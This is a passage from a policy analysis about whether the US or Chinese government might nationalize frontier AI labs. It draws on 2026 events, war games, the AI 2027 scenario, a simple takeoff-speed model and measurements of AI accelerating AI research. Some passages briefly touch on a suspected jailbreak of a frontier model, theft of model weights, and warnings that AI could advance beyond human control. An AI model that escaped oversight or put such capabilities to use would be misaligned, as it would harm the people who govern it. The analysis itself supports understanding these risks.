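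In Schneier and Sanders's account, China could still contribute indirectly to nationalization. Cheap Chinese models could ruin an American lab's business and leave the government to rescue it, even if Beijing merged no labs. This looks remote for now, since investors showed no sign of abandoning Anthropic when it listed in November 2026. The plan would also be poorly suited to a race with China, because Schneier and Sanders want to drop the pursuit of AGI and pay researchers on civil-service terms, and they accept that some would leave.

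### What prompted the interventions of 2026?

American models and disputes prompted nearly all of the US government's actions on AI. The Pentagon banned Claude over contract terms. Mythos's hacking ability led to the June order on early access, and a suspected jailbreak led to the export controls ten days later. The White House Accord followed bad polls and break-ins by American AI agents. Officials discussed government stakes in the labs mainly as a way to share AI's profits.

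China was an indirect factor throughout. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, and the Pentagon wants the best models partly because of China. The Cairo Review considers whether officials had classified evidence that Chinese users had accessed Mythos, but it doubts that this was the main reason for the June controls.

American labs are ahead, so a dangerous new ability will usually appear in the United States first, and officials will have to respond before they know whether China can match it. The next big step toward state control is therefore more likely to follow an American release than a reorganization in Beijing.

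### Beijing's reaction to Mythos

The influence of the United States on China is easier to see. According to The Cairo Review, Mythos was the main reason frontier AI was up for discussion when Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. In early June, reports emerged that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. China's Commerce Ministry began talks with Chinese labs that month about limiting foreign access. Reuters linked the talks partly to concern about Mythos.

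Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, saw the talks as similar to Washington's own moves, with both governments coming to treat their best models as strategic assets. The moves are similar, but their order doesn't prove that one caused the other. Beijing was already angry about Manus and had its own reasons to stop engineers and technology from leaving.

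Chinese officials also stopped well short of a takeover. The ministry's October proposal left online access and open releases largely alone. China had a commercial reason for restraint, since every American restriction makes Chinese models more attractive abroad. As The Cairo Review points out, a model that nobody in Washington can switch off could appeal to a foreign customer who had just lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

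When China faced Mythos, an American model with obvious military uses, it tightened its control over exports and agreed to talk. If China didn't seize its AI labs in response to Mythos, there is less reason to expect the United States to seize its own in response to a Chinese merger, which would at first be only a formal change.

### How each side could mistake the other's controls

Foreign governments often cannot tell whether a state's domestic controls on AI are meant to prevent accidents or to help build weapons. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten another into taking its own.

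| Measure | Likely purpose at home | How the rival could read it |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Stop misuse of a jailbroken model | Washington can commandeer a lab overnight |
| Classified US tests of unreleased models | Find dangerous abilities early | Weapons trials |
| Chinese travel approvals for AI staff | Keep skills and secrets in the country | Scientists are gathering for a secret project |
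| China's national computing network | Put idle chips to work | Beijing is pooling chips for one giant training run |

The Chinese measures in this table closely resemble the warning signs that Barnett and Scher want American intelligence to look for. An analyst who saw Chinese researchers stop traveling and computing power come under central direction could make Flyorov's inference and be wrong.

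Chinese analysts have some reason to suspect that American labs serve the state. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers have worked inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, which these analysts cite as proof. They also cite the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, but that is weaker evidence because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand. American analysts make a similar mistake about China when they treat Chinese labs as already nationalized and overlook how mild the October export rules turned out to be.

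Lab leaders add to the confusion when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. A Chinese official who assumes that the labs and the US government work together may take the comparison as a statement of government policy. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has publicly rejected the comparison, although Nvidia wants to sell chips to China.

Barnett and Scher expect a US national project to alarm other countries, and think it could push China to race harder or threaten sabotage. They rate the risk of war as high under such a project and medium under today's light regulation. However, they argue for an international halt and judge every alternative harshly.

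Talks between the two governments might help a little. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. The Cairo Review expects only narrow agreements, such as ones on incident reporting and crisis communication. Those would at least let officials contact the other government about a move such as a travel ban before drawing conclusions from it.

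### Forecasts of nationalization

Public forecasts are few and loosely worded. In June 2026, Karp predicted full nationalization within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). He didn't define full nationalization or say how many companies it would cover. He was also trying to scare fellow executives into changing course, telling them that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026).

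Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism. He had also mused that it might be better if AGI were a government project. He gave no probability or date, and he has an interest in the outcome.

Prediction markets offer almost no evidence on the question. In November 2024, a commenter on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the commission's report, linked to a market on the site Manifold about a US "Manhattan-like project". Very few people had traded in it, and it did not address nationalization, since Congress could fund such a project without buying shares in any lab.

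A useful question would specify the companies, the threshold and the deadline. One example is whether the US government will own more than half the voting shares of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, or hold legal power to run one of them, by the end of June 2028. If the answer were no, Karp's prediction would be wrong. Aschenbrenner's could still come true, because the government project he predicts might consist entirely of contracts with private companies.

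## What have war games and written scenarios shown?

No government has ever merged its frontier labs, so researchers have studied the possibility through war games and written scenarios. In a war game, people play officials and executives while researchers watch what they do. A written scenario is a dated story about the next few years, which readers can later check against events. Both methods can reveal problems that planners have overlooked. They are much weaker evidence about which government would take control first, because the designers usually had to decide part of that question in advance.

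### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about an AI race. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2024, some of the people behind the game published a study of 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024.

The study found that full nationalization was easier in China. American teams usually formed a partnership between the government and the companies instead, and tended to do so late in the game. When neither government got much involved, American companies usually led.

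The rules made an American government pass extra checks before it could nationalize a company. This was sensible because American law puts more obstacles in the way, but it means the finding about nationalization partly reflects what the designers already believed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each check is a dice roll with a 70% chance of success, and that China must pass one check while the United States must pass two. If each government tried to nationalize in 20 games, China would succeed in about 14 and the United States in about ten, even if both sides' players wanted nationalization equally. American players who knew the odds would probably also try less often, which would widen the difference. A better test would give both governments the same rules and count attempts as well as successes.

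The late partnerships are somewhat better evidence. The extra checks explain why American teams avoided nationalization, but don't obviously explain why they waited so long to choose something milder. The players may have put off acting until the danger was plain, as real governments often do. The American companies' lead is harder to interpret, because it could come from the starting position the designers gave them.

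The players who portrayed China were mostly Western. They could act out what Western experts think Chinese leaders would do, but few would know much about the rivalry between ministries and provinces that could slow China down. The games may therefore make Chinese nationalization look smoother than it would be.

The study also doesn't count outcomes, so "usually" in its findings could mean 25 games or 40. The findings come from what three facilitators remembered, and people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The first sessions took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and the last ended before DeepSeek's R1 surprised both governments, so players in different years had very different ideas of what AI could do.

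### The story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on April 3, 2025, is a written scenario that describes a single future in detail, with two alternative endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They later added that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario drew partly on war games, so it isn't fully independent of the kind of evidence that Intelligence Rising provides.

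The leading American lab in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leader has long preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but officials who fear the American lead persuade him to commit fully to AI.

He begins to nationalize AI research. The labs must start sharing information immediately, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. Nearly half of China's AI compute goes to the collective, along with more than 80% of new chips. The state builds a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure offices and housing where the researchers will eventually move.

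The benefit to China is limited. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, says in a summary that the new site has 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as a single top American lab. China still falls behind in software.

American officials take up the question in early 2027, when OpenBrain shows them a model nearly as good at hacking as the best humans. One cabinet member suggests nationalizing the company, but others call this premature. A staff member writes the president a memo with options ranging from no new action to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry warn him against ruining a successful company, and he settles for extra security requirements in its Pentagon contract. China then steals the model, and the White House tightens its control over OpenBrain.

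In the more hopeful ending, the president goes further and uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American competitors' compute. That is one of the more plausible uses of the law.

### What had happened by December 2026

| In *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's leader commits the state to a race for AGI | Mid-2026 | No public sign of such a decision |
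| Chinese labs must share their findings with each other | Mid-2026 | No reported requirement; labs publish much of their work anyway |
| Nearly half of China's compute serves one project | From mid-2026 | Many competing labs still divide it |
| The best Chinese lab trails by about six months | Mid-2026 | Roughly three to eight months |
| The Pentagon begins contracting with the leading US lab | Late 2026 | The Pentagon had signed with Anthropic in 2025, then banned Claude |
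| US officials consider nationalization and hold off | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

The story estimated China's starting position well. The 12% share of world compute it gave China falls within the range of current estimates, and its six-month gap was a good guess. But it poorly predicted how Beijing would respond to being behind. Chinese policy in 2026 mostly moved away from consolidation, although the government tightened control over what could leave the country.

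The scenario's reasoning about China may be a bigger problem than its date. In the scenario, China's leadership takes control of AI because the country is falling behind, but when China fell behind after ChatGPT, Beijing gave companies more room. Chinese AI policy has no precedent for a takeover prompted by falling behind.

A secret start is still possible, because the story's first step is only an arrangement for sharing information, which foreigners might not notice for months. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, from 2025, proposes detecting a change indirectly, by watching how Chinese censors treat AGI and writing such as *AI 2027*. The censors might handle the subject differently if the leadership came to see AGI as a critical security matter. In November 2026, *Qiushi* openly discussed an intelligence explosion, which by that test gives no sign of a secret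 program. But the test is weak, because a party journal can discuss a danger in general terms while officials keep their own plans quiet.

*AI 2027* depicts much less friction between the US government and AI companies than there was in 2026. OpenBrain tries to stay on good terms with the White House, and officials argue among themselves about nationalization. At that stage, the story has nothing like the June export controls or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Cairo Review argues that disputes over who decides how the military may use a model are what make nationalization plausible, and that the government will become less flexible once it can't do without the model. If so, *AI 2027* may have the wrong trigger for nationalization.

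### The writers' own assessment

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. In February, they estimated that progress on quantitative measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and compute was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%.

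They graded only the predictions for 2025, so China's nationalization wasn't among them. But their estimate of the pace gives a rough way to adjust the story's calendar. The start of nationalization in mid-2026 comes about 15 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 15 months become 20:

| Event in the story | Original date | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
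| China begins to nationalize AI research | Mid-2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 |
| US officials consider nationalization | February 2027 | September 2027 | Early 2028 |

On this calendar, the date for the Chinese prediction has only just arrived, and it would be unfair to call it wrong before the spring of 2027. The adjustment favors the scenario, though, because politics doesn't have to move at the same pace as benchmarks. Officials respond to accidents, elections and arguments with companies, and Washington restricted Anthropic's models well before either version of the calendar has American leaders discussing a takeover.

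One smaller error matters a lot for state control. The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, but the AI Futures Project now thinks the best American labs were within about two months of each other. In the story, a president could gain control of the most advanced AI by taking over one company. With several labs nearly level, the president would have to take over all of them or accept that a lab outside state control might soon take the lead.

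The writers have also changed their minds about timing more than once. In February, Kokotajlo's median year for the full automation of coding was 2029. By late November he thought the full automation of AI research, a harder goal, was slightly more likely than not in 2027, as he told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Because the forecasters have changed their own dates by years within months, a prediction that China will nationalize its labs in a particular summer deserves little confidence.

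### Scenarios that begin with the answer

In July 2026 the same group published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, firm action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments exercise a great deal of control over AI but don't gather the labs into national projects. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately leave their computing facilities vulnerable to destruction by each other, so that none can safely break their agreement. The scenario illustrates how strong state control can work against consolidation. But it isn't evidence that the US or Chinese government would choose this course, because AI Futures Project started from the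 outcome it wanted.

Other collections of scenarios take the concentration of AI development as an assumption. RAND, an American research organization, promoted a set of eight in July 2025. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States while other countries trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens US rivals, especially China. Comparing the two helps a planner see what might depend on centralization, but not how likely a government is to centralize or how long that would take.

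CFG, a European think tank, arranged five scenarios from the same month by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated development is. In one, a shortage of useful data holds AI back, and models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning. Events have already ruled that scenario out. This is a minor flaw in a set meant to cover a wide range, but planners who use such a set need to discard the scenarios that no longer fit.

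### RAND's Two Moonshots

The best recent test of an American reaction to China comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advise the president, with someone acting as the national security adviser to lead the discussion. The crisis comes in two parts:

1. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months.
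2. A leading American AI company announces that it has passed a threshold that it calls AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

The first part is close to the situation in which some people expect Washington to nationalize. The players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation instead. They also thought the government could help the labs by giving them access to sensitive or even classified data, and they wanted a framework for it to work with private companies as AI became more powerful. Predd and colleagues don't list nationalization among their main takeaways.

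RAND's result agrees with the American partnerships in Intelligence Rising, and it doesn't depend on the extra checks in that game's rules. But American policy experts may share a preference for partnerships that they would carry into any exercise. The second part of the scenario also makes cooperation easy, because the company asks the government for help. A scenario in which the lab refused to cooperate, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would have been a harder test.

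Players might have reacted differently if the Chinese program had already produced an alarming model. They had only a plan to judge, and they spent much of their effort trying to determine whether the technical claims behind it were true. They also had difficulty judging whether the American company had reached AGI, as it claimed.

The format also has limits. Sessions last two hours, so players have time to propose a new partnership but not to find out whether Congress would fund it or a court would block it. Everybody plays the American side, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond. The published findings describe common themes without giving the number of players or runs behind each one.

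RAND has far more material than these six runs. Girven, who introduced the exercises for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people in a typical session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. If RAND published how often players across these runs chose partnership, compulsion or a takeover, and what they had just learned each time, outsiders could make comparisons that the Intelligence Rising study doesn't allow.

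Players in Two Moonshots disagreed most about time and about the value of being first. Those who feared falling behind more than they feared the technology wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the most aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

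## How does takeoff speed change which state gains control first?

The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about how much time they had. The amount of time strongly affects how much a government gains by merging its labs before its rival does.

### A simple model

The model below is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions, not forecasts. Leaders in both countries recognize the stakes at month 0, and the leading American lab reaches decisive capability at month W. Consolidation takes C months in China and U months in the United States. Research continues at its ordinary speed until consolidation is complete, then runs at s times that speed. If s is 1.5, a consolidated project does 18 months' work in a year.

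Suppose both mergers finish before month W. China's merged project then has W − C months at the higher speed, which adds (s − 1) × (W − C) months of progress. The American project adds (s − 1) × (W − U). A merger that is still under way at month W adds nothing. Subtracting the American gain from the Chinese one gives China's relative gain by month W:

(s − 1) × [min(W, U) − min(W, C)]

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The part in square brackets is China's head start, the number of months before W in which China has a merged project and the United States doesn't.

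In the table, C is 6 months, U is 18 months and the capability gap is 6 months. The value for C is probably generous to China, given that merging its two state-owned train makers took about five months.

| W | China's head start | Gain if s = 1.25 | Gain if s = 1.5 | Gain if s = 2 | s needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No value is enough |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
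| 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1.5 |

At W = 3, China is still moving people and machines when the American lab finishes, so deciding faster doesn't help it. At W = 12, China has had a merged project for six months by then, but it catches up only if the merger doubled its research speed. At W = 36, a 50% increase in research speed is enough for China to catch up.

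The last two rows are identical because the American merger is complete at month 18. From then on, both projects run at the higher speed and China stops gaining. A three-year takeoff is therefore no better for China than an 18-month one, unless the United States never merges its labs.

### When merging first is a mistake

If a merger slows research, s is below 1 and China's head start sets it back. With s at 0.8, China loses 1.2 months by W = 12 and 2.4 months by W = 36, so the gap grows from 6 months to 7.2 and 8.4 months respectively. This assumes the Americans also merge their labs at month 18. If they saw what had happened in China and kept their labs separate, China would lose six months by month 36 and the gap would double to 12 months.

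China also loses ground if the United States responds faster. With s at 1.5 and W at 12, China would fall another two months behind if a crisis led American labs to merge in two months while China still took six. US officials have stopped a lab's product within days, but a two-month merger would be far harder. It would probably require a law already passed by Congress and willing companies. If s were below 1, a faster US response would hurt the United States instead.

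The basic model also leaves out disruption during the merger. Suppose each merger stops work for three months shortly before it is complete. At W = 12, only China has lost three months, so it needs s = 2.5 instead of 2. At W = 36, both countries have lost three months, so the stoppages cancel out and China still needs s = 1.5. Disruption therefore does more harm to the country that merges first when takeoff is short than when it is long.

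### Which government controls its own labs in time?

A government could be the second to gain control of its labs and still do so before they became decisive. The US government has to finish its merger by month W. The Chinese government has longer because, at ordinary speed, its labs reach the same capability six months after the American ones.

| W | US labs arrive | US merger complete by then? | Chinese labs arrive | Chinese merger complete by then? |
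|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Month 3 | No | Month 9 | Yes |
| 12 | Month 12 | No | Month 18 | Yes |
| 36 | Month 36 | Yes | Month 42 | Yes |

A faster merged project would make the Chinese dates earlier. With s at 1.5 and W at 12, Chinese labs would arrive at month 14 instead of month 18, still eight months after Beijing would have gained control.

So China's government controls its labs in time in every row, partly because those labs are behind. This might be of little benefit to it, because if decisive capability gives its holder a lasting advantage, an American company that reached it at month 3, outside any government's full control, might be able to stop Chinese labs from reaching it at month 9.

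In this table, control means a working joint project. A veto over releases takes much less time to set up, and the June 2026 export controls suggest that Washington could impose one even if W were three months. But a lab could reach decisive capability without releasing anything.

### Late recognition, fading gains and faster progress

If Chinese leaders recognize the stakes three months after American leaders do, China's merger finishes at month 9. If W = 12, this cuts China's head start from six months to three, and China needs to triple its research speed to close the gap. If Chinese leaders recognize the stakes 12 months late, both countries' mergers finish at month 18 and China gains nothing, whatever the value of W.

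A delay in the American merger matters only if takeoff is slow enough. A six-month delay changes nothing at W = 12, because the merger would not have finished by then anyway. At W = 36, the same delay extends China's head start from 12 months to 18 and lowers the speed China needs from 1.5 to about 1.33.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a simple formula that gives a rough way to estimate s. The formula gives equal weight to researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments, so research speed rises with the square root of compute if the staff stays the same. Pooling half of China's chips would give a lab that started with a fifth of them 2.5 times as much compute, making s about 1.6. That is enough to close a six-month gap if W is 18 or more. If W is 12, the lab would need four times its original compute.

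Even 1.6 is probably too high, because the formula treats all chips as equally useful and China's chips are not. Cotra also notes that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so a lab needs ever more labor or compute to sustain a faster pace. A merger adds compute only once, so its effect would be strongest at the start and then fade. A constant s therefore overstates the benefit to whichever country merges.

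The two countries could also have different values of s. Suppose China's merger raises research speed by 25% and the American merger raises it by 50%. By month 36, China has gained 7.5 months from its merger and the United States has gained nine, so China has gained 1.5 months less even though it merged a year earlier.

In the model, every month of progress is equal, but a lab whose AI speeds up its research makes more progress each month. Suppose the leading American lab's pace doubles at month 0 and again at month 6. Chinese labs follow the same path six months later because the AI helping their researchers is also six months behind.

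| Month | US pace over the previous six months | Chinese pace over the same period | Gap in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

Chinese labs remain six months behind throughout, but the gap in capability quadruples. A merger completed at month 6 would have to triple China's speed to close the gap by month 12, rather than double it, as in the basic model. For a country that is behind, acceleration therefore shortens W and makes each remaining month of the gap harder to close.

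This example assumes that Chinese labs can use only their own AI. If their engineers can use American models, or steal one, their pace will be closer to the American pace. A merged project would also get better AI earlier, which would speed it up further. Both effects are hard to quantify.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors had probably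 mattered more in late 2025.

The speed-up estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other labs. Many of the tasks also have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that the team found most informative. Anthropic redacted it because it could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

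Doubling overall progress requires a much bigger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the team, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. AI speeds up only the methods, so they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better methods come from researchers' labor and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to become four to nine times as productive.
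3. The easy improvements go first. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well, but the calculation depends heavily on the formula. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary labor speed-up at around five times and says the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic had earlier suggested about 40. A staff survey therefore can't establish how fast AI is progressing, even if everyone answers honestly.

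Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

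Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July. Claude examined how people and AI did each task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. A model may well misjudge its own contribution, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact share, provided the graders made similar mistakes in both months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. Success varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

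Researchers' use of AI grew even faster than its success at tasks. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), posted on September 6, had put the figure for mid-August at just over $600. By then OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. People still set the priorities, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

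OpenAI expects the work that AI does worst to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. If agents did four fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. Better agents wouldn't speed it up further until they could do some of the remaining fifth. Compute for experiments also limits the pace of research, especially in China.

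Some of the recent acceleration in AI capabilities may come from new methods rather than from a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of capability. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

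None of these measurements covers a Chinese lab. If Chinese developers get a similar boost from their own models, the gap in months might stay the same. If they get a smaller boost, the gap will widen even if neither government acts.

### What officials can see

These measurements also suggest that the two governments may not recognize the stakes at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The sustained acceleration shows up once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Analysts in Beijing who rely on public releases would see it later than officials in Washington who had asked for the internal data.

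Even specialists with full access to a company's data may disagree about whether its models have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic's August risk report concluded that the company's models hadn't crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. If specialists with private data can't agree, a president or a Politburo member will have a hard time too. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access similar to its own risk teams', which could shorten the American recognition lag if the evaluators are allowed to tell officials what they find.

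### Forecasts of takeoff

The METR assessment led forecasters to expect advanced AI much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, calculate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

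Earlier in the year, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then changed little. The jump in November was based mainly on a single assessment of one company, and much of the evidence was hidden.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though she doesn't call this the most likely outcome. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

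OpenAI aims to have a human-supervised automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's goal isn't a neutral forecast, but OpenAI said in September that it had met its previous goal, a system that could do the work of a research intern. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a slower schedule in February, in which the takeoff in *AI 2027* would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace.

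| Estimate | Milestone | Date | Months from early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | Superintelligence | By November 2027 | Up to 11 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | 1 to 13 |
| OpenAI's goal | Automated AI researcher under supervision | March 2028 | About 15 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February | Superintelligence | Mid-2029 | About 30 |

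None of these dates is a direct estimate of W. A lab could have an automated researcher and still be some way from a lasting advantage over other countries. W also starts in the month when leaders recognize the stakes, and that month may not have come yet.

If both governments had recognized them in December 2026, the estimates would support a W of roughly 12 to 30 months. The lower end assumes that decisive capability follows soon after automated research arrives in 2027. A W below 12 can't be ruled out, and one well above 30 is quite possible. Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, which leaves most of the probability on a later explosion or none. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) is also skeptical. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, found a similar split among experts, some of whom saw AI's role in research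 as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

In the model, China's head start can matter in a takeoff of 12 to 30 months, but only if China uses it very productively. China would need to double its research speed at the short end of that range and raise it by half from month 18 on, before any allowance for accelerating progress. An American merger takes 18 months, which is within the same range, so a small error in the estimate of takeoff length or merger time could change whether Washington has a joint project in time.

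Late recognition could push W well below this range. If leaders act only once a lab has replaced its human researchers, and decisive capability comes six months later, W is six months. China's merger then finishes just as that capability arrives, and neither country gains anything from merging.

### Does speed or politics matter more?

Whether one power becomes dominant depends on how fast takeoff happens and what governments do about it, and people disagree about which matters more.

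A fast takeoff may leave governments too little time to act. More than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement warning that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier development everywhere. If governments can't act in time, the country that leads when takeoff starts will probably stay ahead, whatever its government decides later.

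Some evidence suggests that modest controls do little. On August 7, OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where researchers could run it. Over the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The same might happen if a government ordered a lab to stop work on one model.

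Dario Amodei argues that politics matters. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that labs had to slow the growth in capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued more broadly in November that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He was writing about accidents and misuse, not about which country would dominate, but his point also applies to W, which is partly a choice.

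Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that politics can change the outcome but thinks one country can't do it alone. In his view, making the risk very small requires slowing down for many years, and the American lead over China is much too short for that. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If China refused, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing. A deal that worked would make a single dominant power much less likely, however fast the technical takeoff.

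A fast takeoff doesn't have to produce a single winner. *AI 2027* is one of the fastest published scenarios, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Yet China stays nearly level with the United States in it because Chinese spies steal the leading American AI system. Theft could close a six-month gap in a day, which no merger in the model can do. Whether theft succeeds depends largely on security decisions that governments and labs make beforehand.

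In the model, politics matters more than takeoff speed unless takeoff is very short. With s at 1.5, lengthening W from 12 months to 36 raises China's gain from three months to six. Cutting the American merger time from 18 months to two, with W left at 12, has a larger effect of five months, turning China's three-month gain into a two-month loss. At W = 3, the same cut shifts the result by only half a month. In a takeoff that short, the decisions that matter are those made beforehand, such as how well a lab has protected its weights and whether Congress has already passed a law.

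American restraint could matter more than a Chinese merger. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the proposal with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers kept using the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

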